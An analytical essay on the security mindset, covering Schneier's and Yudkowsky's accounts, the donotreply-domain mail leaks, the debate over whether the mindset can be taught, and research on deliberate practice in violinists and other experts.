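# Teaching the security mindset: whether practice works, and what exercises have been proposed

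## What the security mindset is

The security mindset is the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail, including ways that depend on one's own mistaken assumptions. The term comes from computer security, but people also apply it to shops, elections and laws. It is unclear who coined it. A contributor to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, names the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier as the mindset's outspoken advocate but says they don't know where the term came from. Later writers repeat the examples from Schneier's short 2008 essay.

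In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card for the buyer to fill in with an address, and the manufacturer would then mail the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, while Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone a customer named. He also describes SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to one owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier saw that he could instead paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

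Both products work for an honest customer. The ant company treats an address on a card as a request from the person who lives there, and the police would treat a mark on a necklace as a sign of who owns it. Someone can deliberately make either inference wrong. A *vulnerability* is a flaw like this, which lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. The system can be exploited without malfunctioning, as when the ant company fills a prankster's order the same way it fills any other.

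Schneier also describes a student who picked up her car after a service at a dealership by giving the attendant her last name. Most customers would be glad of the convenience, but she asked whether anyone who knew a customer's name could take that customer's car. She then considered how a thief would do it and whether such a lax check made sense for the dealership. Deciding whether the check makes sense requires a *threat model*, a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what those attackers can do. A dealership might plan for a thief who overhears a surname and decide to ignore one who bribes the attendant. Schneier thought people could quibble with her analysis, over insurance for instance, but he put those quibbles down to domain expertise. He thought it more important that she had noticed the check and questioned it.

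He contrasts this with engineering, saying that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Within hours, several readers commented under the essay that good engineers study failure all the time, and one recalled that Henry Petroski's *To Engineer Is Human*, a book on that theme, was required reading in his first year. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, suggested a different distinction. He said engineers ask about unintelligent failures, such as when the wind load on a building exceeds its design or lightning strikes a power line, while security people ask about intelligent failures, which somebody has arranged.

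Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the safety of artificial intelligence, illustrated that difference with numbers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2017. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so. At a billion random inputs a second, the expected wait is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. If inputs arrive only at random, an engineer can ignore the flaw. But an attacker who understands the program does not choose inputs at random, and may find a bad one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky adds that the attacker's intelligence matters less than the fact that something is searching for the rare states, so their rarity no longer protects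 anyone.

Some engineers already work to that standard. One commenter on a reply to Schneier's essay wrote that systems running many processes at once go through so many billions of events that chance exposes flaws no human adversary would think of. He said he therefore models failures as deliberate attacks even when nobody is attacking. Schneier's contrast better describes what builders usually pay attention to than what good engineers can do. The programmer Emmett Shear commented under the essay that he did both jobs at his own company but could not do them on the same day.

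### Harmless failures

Sending a stranger unwanted ants does very little harm, so a reader may ask why the ant farm example matters. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, addressed that question within a week in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He defines a harmless failure as a case where an adversary can cause an odd outcome that does no direct damage. He wrote that people with the security mindset find such cases irritating and remember them, because a clever adversary can often combine several into something dangerous.

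Felten's illustration was then in the news. Companies that sent bulk email and did not want replies often used an invented return address, such as donotreply@donotreply.com. Chet Faliszek, a Seattle programmer, had bought donotreply.com for fun around 2000, so the replies went to him. Shostack + Friends' *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), a security blog post summarizing Brian Krebs's *Washington Post* report, lists customer mail from Capital One and Merrill Lynch among what he received, along with network diagrams and vulnerability data from Yardville National Bank. Much of the danger came from the automatic notices that mail servers may return to the sender's address when a message cannot be delivered. These notices may include a copy of the original message, and Felten mentions bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq among their contents. Faliszek told Krebs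 that companies constantly threatened to sue him for having their documents, according to Consumerist's *The Man Who Owns DoNotReply.com Knows All The Secrets Of The World* (2008).

Felten saw two ways to avoid the problem. A sender could think hard about what mail might arrive at donotreply.com and realise that some of it was sensitive. Or the sender could decide that sending mail to a stranger's domain was bad in itself and prevent it without working out the consequences. The second approach protects even senders who would not have foreseen the harm. It would also have taken almost no effort in this case, since a company could have used a donotreply address at its own domain, as the Shostack blog suggested, or one of the domain names that RFC 2606, an internet standard, reserves so that nobody can register them. The argument is weaker where prevention takes more work. Uncle Milton, for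 example, would have had to verify every address on every card to prevent a few people from receiving unwanted ants.

The Russian security magazine Xakep reported another case of the same failure in *Исследователь купил домен noreply.net и получает сотни тысяч писем* (2026). Cory Solovewicz, a security researcher, bought noreply.net in 2024 and received 401,796 messages there from December of that year, 28,365 of them with attachments. Another security specialist, Mike Sheward, paid about 15 dollars for deleteduser.com and received mail from three organisations within the first hour.

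Felten inferred that the senders must have considered replies to donotreply.com and judged them harmless, but this is less certain than he supposed. A commenter on his post doubted that they had considered replies at all. In the commenter's view, a sender who writes "do not reply" takes the matter as settled and forgets that people reply anyway and that software doesn't understand the instruction. Solovewicz's guess is closer to the commenter's. In a conference talk that the Spanish technology site Xataka covered in *Parecía la dirección de correo más inútil de Internet*, he suggested that people assume "noreply" means an address is safe and that nobody uses it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because someone who saw the problem and dismissed it needs better judgement about anomalies, while someone who never saw it needs a habit of looking for problems.

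### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two parts. The first, which he calls *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The second, which he considers harder, is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions by redesigning a system so that its safety depends on fewer of them. A character in his dialogue proposes calling this *deep security*. Yudkowsky says the division is his own, and it does not appear in Schneier's essay, but he maintains that security professionals already mean both parts when they say "security mindset".

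He illustrates the difference with a computer that has to check its users' passwords. The simplest design keeps the passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid imagines somebody reading the file and hides it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it, then worries about the key and hides that too. Each measure counters an attack but leaves the designer relying on something else.

| Design | What the designer still has to assume |
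|---|---|
| Hide the password file | No attacker can read the file by any route, including a bug in the code that hides it |
| Encrypt the file | No attacker who gets the file can also get the key, which the computer must keep in order to check passwords |
| Hide the key, or several keys, in separate places | An attacker who can read one hidden place cannot read the others |
| Store only a one-way hash of each password | No attacker can reverse the hash, guess the password, or read it from memory as the user logs in |

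Hiding the keys adds less protection than it seems to, because the attacker's chances of finding each one are not independent. If they were independent, and each were one in ten, the odds of finding all seven keys would be one in ten million. But a single bug that lets the attacker read the disk directly exposes every key at once, which puts the odds back near one in ten. Every extra piece of hiding code is another place for such a bug.

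A one-way hash is a function that a computer can easily run forwards but cannot feasibly run backwards. When a user chooses a password, the computer hashes it and stores only the result in a file. At each login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the two results. An attacker who copies the file gets only the hashes, and typing one at the login prompt fails because the computer hashes it again. The system's security no longer depends on assuming that nobody will ever read the file or trick the computer into decrypting it, since the computer stores nothing it could decrypt.

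Even when passwords are hashed, an attacker can still try common ones such as "password", or might find a weakness in the hash function. Yudkowsky's expert therefore also restricts access to the file, as a second line of defence, and adds a salt, a random string mixed into each password before hashing, which forces an attacker to guess each account's password separately. Yudkowsky accepts these familiar precautions but objects to a design that relies mainly on them.

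In the dialogue, a sceptical philanthropist objects that this looks like a difference in cleverness, not in kind. Yudkowsky concedes that real categories are fuzzy and says only that he suspects a distinct skill. The password example cannot settle the question, because hashing is a standard technique and a programmer who has merely read about it will choose it without any special turn of mind. The example does show that one activity produces a list of blocked attacks, while the other produces a shorter list of things that have to be true. According to the LessWrong wiki, this difference matters because a designer can find and patch flaws forever without gaining any positive reason to think the system secure.

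The stray email example shows the same contrast as the password file. According to Xakep, Solovewicz and Sheward have bought more than 30 domains like noreply.net to keep them from criminals. Solovewicz also checked 7,136 candidate domains and found 328 set up to accept mail for any address. Buying domains one by one is ordinary paranoia, and there will always be more plausible names to buy. A sender who instead uses an address ending in .invalid, which nobody can register, doesn't have to assume anything about who owns the domain.

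People with the security mindset also take seemingly harmless failures seriously. Yudkowsky cites OpenBSD, a project to build a secure operating system, whose developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. To them, a crash proves that some code does not behave as they believed, and they do not know what else that code might do. An ordinary paranoid would rank a crash below data theft until someone proved that an attacker could use the crash to steal data.

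### What "can it be taught?" runs together

Three terms from the study of learning recur in arguments over whether people can acquire the security mindset. *Deliberate practice* is effortful, repeated training on tasks that target a specific weakness, with prompt feedback. Job experience alone does not qualify, because a programmer can write code for a decade without anyone showing her which flaws she missed. *Tacit knowledge* is what a person knows how to use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. If much of the security mindset is tacit, explaining it will accomplish little, but coached practice might still help. *Transfer* is applying a skill learned on one kind of task to a different kind, as when a student who has learned to find flaws in web applications spots one in a pharmacy's procedure for handing out prescriptions.

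Schneier suspects that the mindset is harder to teach than any technical specialty, and Yudkowsky doubts that everyone can learn the deeper half of it. But teaching it could mean several different things, and a course might achieve only one of them.

The easiest thing to test is whether people can get better at finding flaws when asked, since a teacher can hand out a design and count the flaws each student reports. But asking alone does not always help. Yudkowsky describes beginners who invent a weak cipher that combines the message with a repeated password. Asked what could go wrong, such an inventor may reply that the cipher is so strong that an owner who lost the password would never recover the data. The inventor has answered the question without taking the viewpoint of someone who wants to break the cipher.

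Schneier wrote that security professionals cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it, and he used "mindset" to mean this involuntary noticing. An exam cannot measure it, because students taking one have been told to look for weaknesses. Even the student at the dealership is an ambiguous case. Her computer-security professor encouraged students to publish security reviews of everyday things, so she had a reason to look for flaws that most customers lack. It is also not obvious that people should want to have the habit all the time. One commenter on Schneier's essay, who does not always lock his car, thought that a life spent viewing every possible threat would be a crippled one.

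People who apply the security mindset in a field they know may not apply it in one they don't. Schneier hopes they will, and recommends asking whether one could obey the letter of a law and defeat its purpose, or what an unscrupulous author could have done with an advertisement. Yudkowsky wants people to apply it to artificial intelligence. When a colleague assured him that a system improving itself overnight was unlikely to gain power fast enough to matter, he answered that the program should measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer had checked it, so that nobody would have to guess the speed. Failure in a new field is hard to interpret, however, because an observer who sees only a bad design cannot tell whether the designer lacked the mindset or the knowledge of chemistry, law or mathematics needed to apply it. Someone who has never heard of one-way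 functions will not think of hashing passwords, however suspicious she is of the file that stores them.

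## The dispute over whether it can be taught

Most of the people who have argued over teaching the security mindset are practitioners reasoning from their own experience, and some say they have no data. None of them thinks practice is useless, but they disagree about how much an ordinary programmer can gain from it, whether advice helps at all, and whether there is a single mindset to teach.

### Schneier's comparison

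In his 2008 essay, Schneier wrote that he had often speculated about how much of the mindset is innate. He concluded that cryptography, safecracking and document forgery are far easier to teach than the mindset. He was assuming that knowing how a lock works is separate from being inclined to ask how it might fail.

The example of the student at the car dealership supports the first assumption, since she needed no technical knowledge to question the attendant's check. Schneier gave no evidence for the second. John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security class, pointed this out in a reply to Yudkowsky's dialogue on LessWrong. He wrote that Schneier seemed to teach mostly in government and law, and so might have little experience to support the comparison.

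Schneier was more hopeful elsewhere in the same essay. He wrote that anyone can exercise the mindset by trying to see the world as an attacker would, and he expected that teaching it to designers would make future systems more secure. This fits with his remark that good professionals cannot help noticing weaknesses, if anyone can adopt the attacker's view briefly but the involuntary habit takes much longer to form. He made the comparison to explain his interest in Tadayoshi Kohno's attempt to teach the mindset to undergraduates, so he evidently regarded the question as open.

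Charles Severance, who teaches at the University of Michigan, later interviewed Schneier for a magazine article titled *Bruce Schneier*. Schneier advised students to study whatever interested them. He said that someone who gets a job securing VPNs, which are encrypted connections across a public network, can easily learn how VPNs work, and that the hard part is learning how to think about security. Severance himself went further, writing that nobody can teach the security mindset directly, because no textbook has a section of principles that would turn a reader into an expert, and that the mindset takes a long time to develop. He did not say how long it takes or how he knew. He recommended open-ended challenges, so he presumably thought students could learn it indirectly.

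Maxwell's class had covered a list of principles, including least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs, and default deny, which means refusing anything not expressly allowed. Maxwell thought such principles fell somewhere between a checklist and a set of prompts for someone who is stuck, and he suggested collecting them with examples of each in use. He guessed that professionals absorb similar rules of thumb by seeing many flaws. If he is right, students could acquire the mindset from enough examples even if much of it is tacit. But a list that reminds experts of what they already know may do little for beginners.

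Maxwell was less sure that anyone could teach the pleasure of impudently breaking a system's assumptions, because the relationship between teacher and student works against it. In a *New York Times* opinion piece, Wolff (2018), who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, urged educators to consider both the rules and principles they know how to teach and how to encourage students to break those rules.

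### The inventor of an unbreakable cipher

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim than Schneier does. He thinks some people may be unable to take an attacker's view of their own work, and his main example is the inventor of the repeated-password cipher, which he calls Fast XOR. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A computer stores the letter H as 01001000 and the letter k as 01101011, so XORing them gives 00100011. XORing that result with k again restores H, so the same password can scramble and unscramble a message. If the message is longer than the password, the inventor repeats the password to cover it.

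Writing *m* for a character of the message, *k* for the password character that covers it and *c* for the scrambled result, the cipher is

*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, and therefore *k* = *c* ⊕ *m*.

Anyone who guesses part of the message can therefore work out part of the password. If a letter opens with "Dear" and a space, XORing those five characters with the first five scrambled ones gives the first five characters of the password. Many computer files are even less secure because they contain long runs of zeros. XORing a character with zero leaves it unchanged, so the password appears repeatedly in the scrambled file.

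The inventor already understands XOR and needs to know little else to find these attacks. Yet when asked for flaws, the inventor can name only a lost password, a saboteur who tampers with the code, or a computer that spontaneously disobeys its program. Yudkowsky infers that such people cannot take the viewpoint of someone who wants the cipher to break. He compares them to political partisans who cannot state the other side's case in terms the other side would accept.

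The example rules out some other explanations, because the inventor has the relevant knowledge and somebody has explicitly asked for flaws. But it describes a person before any training, so it doesn't show whether the inventor could find the flaws in an eleventh cipher after learning how ten others were broken. Yudkowsky also describes a type of person he and other professionals have met, without saying how common the type is. Professionals would mostly meet beginners who had not tried to attack their own XOR ciphers, because a beginner who did would probably break his cipher within minutes and throw it away.

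Yudkowsky is unsure of the cause. He suggests that these people may have the mental wiring, but that an instinctive "political off-switch" may stop them from using it. One could test this by giving the inventor the same cipher and saying that a rival designed it. An inventor who still offers nothing useful has some other problem, but one who breaks the cipher had the ability all along and needs practice in applying it to his own work.

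John Kelsey, a former security consultant, wrote in a comment on Shostack + Friends Blog's *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008) that designers usually like their systems and want them to be secure, so they spend their time on reasons why attacks are impossible. Kelsey would sit down with a designer and ask questions as someone who wanted to find an attack. Major problems often came out at the second or third question, and the designer often already had all the information needed to find them. Yet Kelsey also suspected, "without any data at all", that the attacker's mindset is a talent which people can develop or ignore but probably not create. His consulting stories do not require that conclusion, since a habit of asking hostile questions might have been enough for these designers to find the attacks themselves.

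Yudkowsky concedes that talent benefits vastly from practice. He compares the security mindset to programming, which some children pick up at five from a page of simple programs and some adults struggle with at twenty-five. The child still becomes far better with practice, and advice may help the adult struggle a little less. He also accepts that training methods exist for ordinary paranoia, such as classes in which students attack everyday systems, and he advises training that skill first.

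He is more pessimistic about deep security. He warns that many people may be unable to think that way. When a character asks how to train it, the expert can only suggest writing down one's assumptions as an exercise, which she expects to fail. He advises people who cannot acquire the skill to learn the standard solutions, ask a professional to check their reasoning, and then listen. But he does not want readers to rule themselves out too early, and he encourages anyone who can feel the difference between deep and shallow ideas to try producing deep ones.

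### The argument from the insecure Internet

Yudkowsky's other argument starts from the state of the Internet. If a handful of platitudes could enable people to design secure software, his expert says, the Internet would look very different. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Programmers have had access to good advice about security.
2. If advice gave people the mindset, many programmers would now have it.
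3. If many programmers had the mindset, the systems they build would be secure.
4. Those systems are not secure.

Advice therefore does not give people the mindset. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky makes the same kind of argument about intelligence and programming skill. His expert says that people can be generally intelligent or able programmers and still lack either half of the mindset, because otherwise the Internet would be far more secure.

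Both versions depend on the third premise, that people who know how to build secure systems will build them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave a reason to doubt this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

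Anderson attributed the difference in fraud to who bore the losses, without supposing that American bank engineers thought differently. Four countries are too few to rule out other differences between their banks as the cause. But his comparison does match a difference in incentives with a difference in fraud, whereas Yudkowsky infers a lack of ability from insecurity alone.

Firms can also have good commercial reasons to sell software they know to be weak. When a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first firm to attract a large following may end up with most of the market. Anderson therefore considered it perfectly rational, in many such markets, to ship a product on Tuesday and get it right by version 3. Yudkowsky's own figures support this view. The expert in his *Logistic Success Curve* dialogue says that building a new kind of system securely takes at least two more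 years or 50 per cent more time, whichever is less, so a careless team could finish in twelve months what would take a careful one eighteen. She also accepts that programmers whose product is already late are right to fix the bugs that show up in testing and then ship, if nobody has much reason to attack the software.

People who learn the skill may not be able to sell it. Anderson borrows an example from economics in which a market holds 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will not pay $3,000 for a car that might be bad, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. He uses this to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an executive who lacks the security mindset cannot tell who has it, and may appoint someone who merely talks well about risk. If so,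 companies might still build insecure systems even if a course produced many capable graduates.

Anderson also described a problem that would remain even if defenders were skilled and well paid. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each would take an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Between them they appear at a rate of one per thousand hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one bug in that time. A defender with ten million hours of testing should find about ten thousand, which is only 1 per cent of the total, so there is roughly a 99 per cent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper has 100,000 and 10 per cent, but his starting figures give the smaller numbers, which favour the attacker even more.)

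The defender's best hope is to change the design, for instance by using a compiler that removes a whole class of bugs, or by making the part that security depends on small enough to check completely. Yudkowsky calls this kind of solution deep security, so the skill is still very useful under Anderson's model. But Anderson doubted that vendors would soon adopt a small critical core, because it would make applications harder to write and so the platform less attractive to developers.

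Maxwell had seen weak incentives for security at two employers. He observed that engineers are not promoted for silently preventing an attack and probably keep their jobs if they let one through. One employer had suffered a major data breach just before he joined and had paid expensive consultants to review its code, but it hired no security team afterwards and did not take a basic step that would have prevented the same vulnerability from recurring. The other had a security team, but attackers exploited a page on which an engineer had used the standard print function instead of a safe version. Searching the code for the standard function would have found the mistake.

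Schneier also accepts much of this. In *Economics of Security*, he writes that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses from failure, and he credits Anderson with reaching the idea independently.

Incentives do not explain everything. The inventor of Fast XOR wants a strong cipher and gains nothing from a weak one. As Yudkowsky points out, a firm also needs someone who can see which failures would ruin it before it can decide what to spend on preventing them. But if firms would ship insecure software whether or not their programmers had the mindset, the state of the Internet is very weak evidence of how many programmers have it or could learn it. Even if all four premises were true, they would count only against teaching the mindset by advice, not by practice. Most people who take swimming lessons learn to swim, though they could not have learned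 just by reading about it.

The claim about intelligence has some independent support from Kelsey, who had worked with "stunningly brilliant" people who seemed to lack the attacker's mindset, and with less brilliant people who had it. He thought the difference was partly that some people enjoy breaking things enough to stand in the shower thinking about a new scheme until the water runs cold. That would help explain why a clever person might never develop the skill, but it would not show that they couldn't, since someone paid or graded for finding flaws has a reason to practise even without enjoying it.

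### One mindset or several

Maxwell called Yudkowsky's evidence for an innate quality "pretty thin". He argued that if people either had the ability or lacked it, scores in his security class should have formed two clusters, but they formed one. This is also weak evidence, because two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The course also covered specific flaws in specific systems, which Schneier would class as domain expertise, so the exam may have measured something other than the mindset.

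Maxwell also doubted that ordinary paranoia and deep security differ in kind, and guessed that they lie on a continuum. Yudkowsky had used password rules to illustrate the difference. A common rule requires capitals, numbers and symbols, so it accepts "rA1nbow!" and rejects "correct horse battery staple". Yudkowsky thought a site should instead estimate the password's entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess, and suspected that a different kind of thinking produced each idea. Maxwell argued that checking for symbols is much easier to program than measuring entropy, that the rule is for people who would otherwise choose "password", and that a programmer usually wants to finish the feature. If so, the same programmer might produce either design, depending on the time available.

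Yudkowsky's OpenBSD example may also be inaccurate. According to a friend of Vadim Fomin's who follows the project, the claim about crashes is untrue of the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a controlled crash is sometimes the right response. The idea of deep security does not depend on this example, but if the friend is right, there is one fewer observed case of people practising it.

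Maxwell suggested replacing the idea of a single quality that people have or lack with three moods that do not usually go together: paranoia, playfulness, and patient diligence. He thought many vulnerabilities were simple bugs, which a programmer could learn to catch by reading code closely before testing it and then counting the bugs missed. In his experience people can improve dramatically at this, although he reports no measurements. The method provides the prompt feedback that deliberate practice requires. He also suspected that a competent programmer who was told that a certain piece of code contained Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in widely used encryption software, would find it given time. However, that programmer would know where to look, which nobody did before the flaw was discovered.

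In the 2008 post that Kelsey commented on, Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, argued that telling people to think like an attacker is of little use. Most people, he said, don't know what matters to an attacker or how one approaches a problem. As a comparison, he had been challenging people to think like a professional chef, and most of them had no idea how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour. Shostack said explicitly that he was not claiming nobody could teach the skill. He preferred to start with the design of the engineers' own software, which they already know, and to give them steps they could follow.

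Ryan Russell replied under the post that a person going into catering does have to learn what thinking like a chef means. Shostack answered that most software engineers had not even tried to learn to think like an attacker, and that when people repeatedly ignore his advice, he looks for advice that works better. Russell then observed that one can teach a programmer to think like an attacker, but that this tends to fail with programmers in general. Much of the disagreement may come from this difference between teaching individuals and teaching a whole profession. A teacher who succeeds with a few volunteers has shown that some people can learn the skill, but an employer needs to know what a short course will do for a whole department.

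In *Against Mindset* (2018), Padmos saw little evidence for a single attitude that lets people think like an attacker. He instead proposed several security-relevant attitudes, each linked to a role in developing a system, and intended the scheme to help in planning courses. A tester, for example, might need persistence in trying strange inputs, while a designer might need reluctance to rely on an unproven assumption. If attitudes like these are largely separate, a course could succeed in teaching one and fail with another, and the question of whether people can learn "the mindset" would have no single answer. To support the proposal, someone would have to measure the attitudes and find that they vary independently.

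### What each position predicts

A researcher could randomly assign programmers to receive general advice, to practise finding flaws with feedback, or to do neither, then have them all look for flaws in familiar and unfamiliar systems and redesign a weak one. None of the writers above specified such a study, but their views imply different results.

| Position | Expected result | Evidence against it |
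|---|---|---|
| Schneier | Technical knowledge improves faster than the tendency to notice flaws unprompted | A short course improves both equally |
| Yudkowsky | Advice does little; practice helps many people find attacks, but some barely improve and few learn to redesign well | Nearly everyone improves at both tasks |
| Maxwell | Most people improve by varying amounts; principles with examples help, and better attackers become somewhat better designers | A distinct group stays near zero despite long practice |
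| Shostack | An instruction to think like an attacker does little; steps that start from the engineer's own design help more | The bare instruction works as well as the steps |
| Padmos | Improvement on one task says little about improvement on another | People who improve on one task reliably improve on the rest |
| Anderson | Trained people may do better in the test, but their employers' products improve little unless the firm bears the cost of failure | Products improve after training while incentives stay the same |

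A researcher could not settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Maxwell with an average score. If 60 of 100 trainees gain ten points each and the other 40 gain nothing, the average gain is six points, the same as if everyone gained six. The researcher would have to examine each trainee's gain, and test them several times, because luck on a single test can hide a real improvement. Maxwell could still reply that the 40 needed more practice, so the training would have to last long enough to make that reply implausible.

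## What research on expertise predicts

Psychologists have long debated the broader question of whether outstanding performers owe their skill to practice or to something they had from the start. Most of the evidence comes from musicians, athletes and chess players, so it applies to the security mindset only by analogy. But it gives a fairly specific picture of what practice must include to help much.

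### Practice, work and method

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, drew on earlier laboratory research to list the conditions under which people learn best. Learners make an effort to improve at a task that suits what they already know, get immediate feedback on each attempt, and then repeat the same task or a similar one. According to the paper, even highly motivated people barely improve without adequate feedback.

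Paid work rarely meets these conditions, because someone who has to deliver a good result today falls back on familiar methods. Their example is a baseball batter, who may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, of which perhaps one or two are relevant to a particular weakness. He can face several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher. Long experience can therefore leave a lot of room for improvement. In one early study they cite, typesetters with about ten years' experience improved their performance by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks when a bonus scheme rewarded them for it.

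Extra hours also do little for someone with a poor method. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, recall a college student who trained for more than 200 hours to memorise random digits and went from 7 digits to 79. Ericsson and colleagues describe related experiments in which a person who only repeated the digits to himself hardly improved, while everyone who linked them to something familiar improved dramatically. They add that observers have sometimes blamed a basic deficit when a person failed to find a better method, although teaching the method could have restarted the improvement.

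Another possible explanation, then, is that Yudkowsky's inventor could think of no attack on his own cipher only because he lacked a method. A teacher could test this by showing him how to list what an attacker would have (the scrambled file, knowledge of how the cipher works, a good guess at the opening words) and then ask what the attacker could work out from it. The explanation would be right if he then broke the next weak cipher by himself.

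### The Berlin violinists

For their main study, Ericsson and colleagues asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to nominate violin students who might become international soloists. The researchers matched the ten who took part by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. The students also rated various activities and kept a diary for a week in 15-minute intervals.

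By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future music teachers for 3,420. Ten professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras reported an average of 7,336 hours by the same age. Of the 30 students, 27 gave practising alone the highest rating for relevance to improvement. Practising alone and playing alone for fun would look much the same to an onlooker, but the students gave them average relevance ratings of 9.82 and 5.67 out of 10.

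Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in how well people eventually perform. They rejected any important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in some sports.

The design cannot support so strong a conclusion, because nobody assigned the students to practise more or less. A child who improves quickly may enjoy practising and get more encouragement to continue, so ability could lead to more practice as well as result from it. Stories about security experts have the same problem. If the best of them spent their teens breaking software every evening, that might show the effect of practice, or it might show which people find breaking software rewarding enough to keep doing it. The violinists also overestimated their current practice by about five hours a week compared with their diaries, though by similar amounts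 in each group, and they had to recall much of their earlier practice from childhood.

### How much practice explains

Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to measure how closely accumulated practice correlates with performance. The average correlation was 0.35. Squaring it gives the share of variance in performance explained by practice, about 12 per cent. That share would be zero if the two were unrelated and 100 per cent if hours of practice predicted performance exactly.

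The same researchers corrected their figures four years later in a *Corrigendum* (2018). The changes were small, and many accounts still repeat the original numbers.

| Field | Share of variance explained, as first published | Corrected share | Number of results in the 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 11 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 28 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 60 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 51 |
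| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 7 |
| All fields | 12% | 14% | 157 |

The figure for professions, which looks discouraging for training programmers, rests on only seven results from 321 people, a mix of computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. The original estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

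None of these percentages measures how much a person gains from training. Suppose every student in a class spends 40 hours looking for flaws and finds three times as many at the end as at the start. Hours of practice would explain none of the variance between students, because they all practiced for the same time, even though the training worked for everybody. Macnamara et al. left out experiments that compared people who were trained with people who weren't, which is the kind of evidence a teacher would most want. As Hambrick and colleagues later put it, nobody disputes that training can massively improve a person's performance; the dispute is over why some people end up better than others.

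The amount of practice people need to reach the same standard varies widely. Hambrick and colleagues discuss a study of a Buenos Aires chess club in which players reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before becoming masters. If the security mindset is at all similar, students will finish a fixed-length course at very different levels, and a teacher should not conclude that the slower ones have reached their limit.

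### The replication and Ericsson's reply

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. They kept the interviewers from knowing which group each violinist belonged to, which the original researchers apparently did not do. They also did not tell the violinists the purpose of the study.

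| Group | Hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Least accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland the best violinists had practised somewhat less than the good ones, though the difference could easily be chance. The least accomplished group had again practised far less than either. Practice no longer explained who among the stronger players became the best, but it still separated them from the weaker ones, and that difference is more useful to a teacher of beginners.

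Macnamara and Maitra report that practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in Cleveland, compared with 48 per cent in Berlin. These numbers are not quite comparable, because the Berlin figure comes from comparing the two stronger groups combined with the weakest, while the Cleveland figure comes from comparing all three groups separately. The test statistics in the 1993 paper imply about 38 per cent for the three Berlin groups. That is within the Cleveland estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 44 per cent, which is wide because there were so few violinists. The replication therefore undermines the neat ordering of the groups more than the size of the overall effect.

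Ericsson's main answer to his critics was that they had counted the wrong activities. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reserve the term deliberate practice for individual training under a qualified teacher, who sets a goal the student can picture and an exercise that gives immediate feedback and allows repeated attempts. They distinguish it from three looser kinds of practice:

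- *Purposeful practice* is solitary work on a particular weakness without a teacher's regular guidance, such as serious chess study.
- *Structured practice* is group training that a coach does not tailor to each person.
- *Naive practice* is simply doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or carrying out one's job.

By this standard, the 2014 meta-analysis included much that did not belong. One study of nursing students counted hours at lectures and seminars. Another asked athletes about several activities, which the meta-analysis added together. International-level athletes spent eight times as many hours in individual coaching as state-level athletes, but the state-level athletes spent nearly twice as many watching their sport on television. Adding these hours together hides the difference in coaching.

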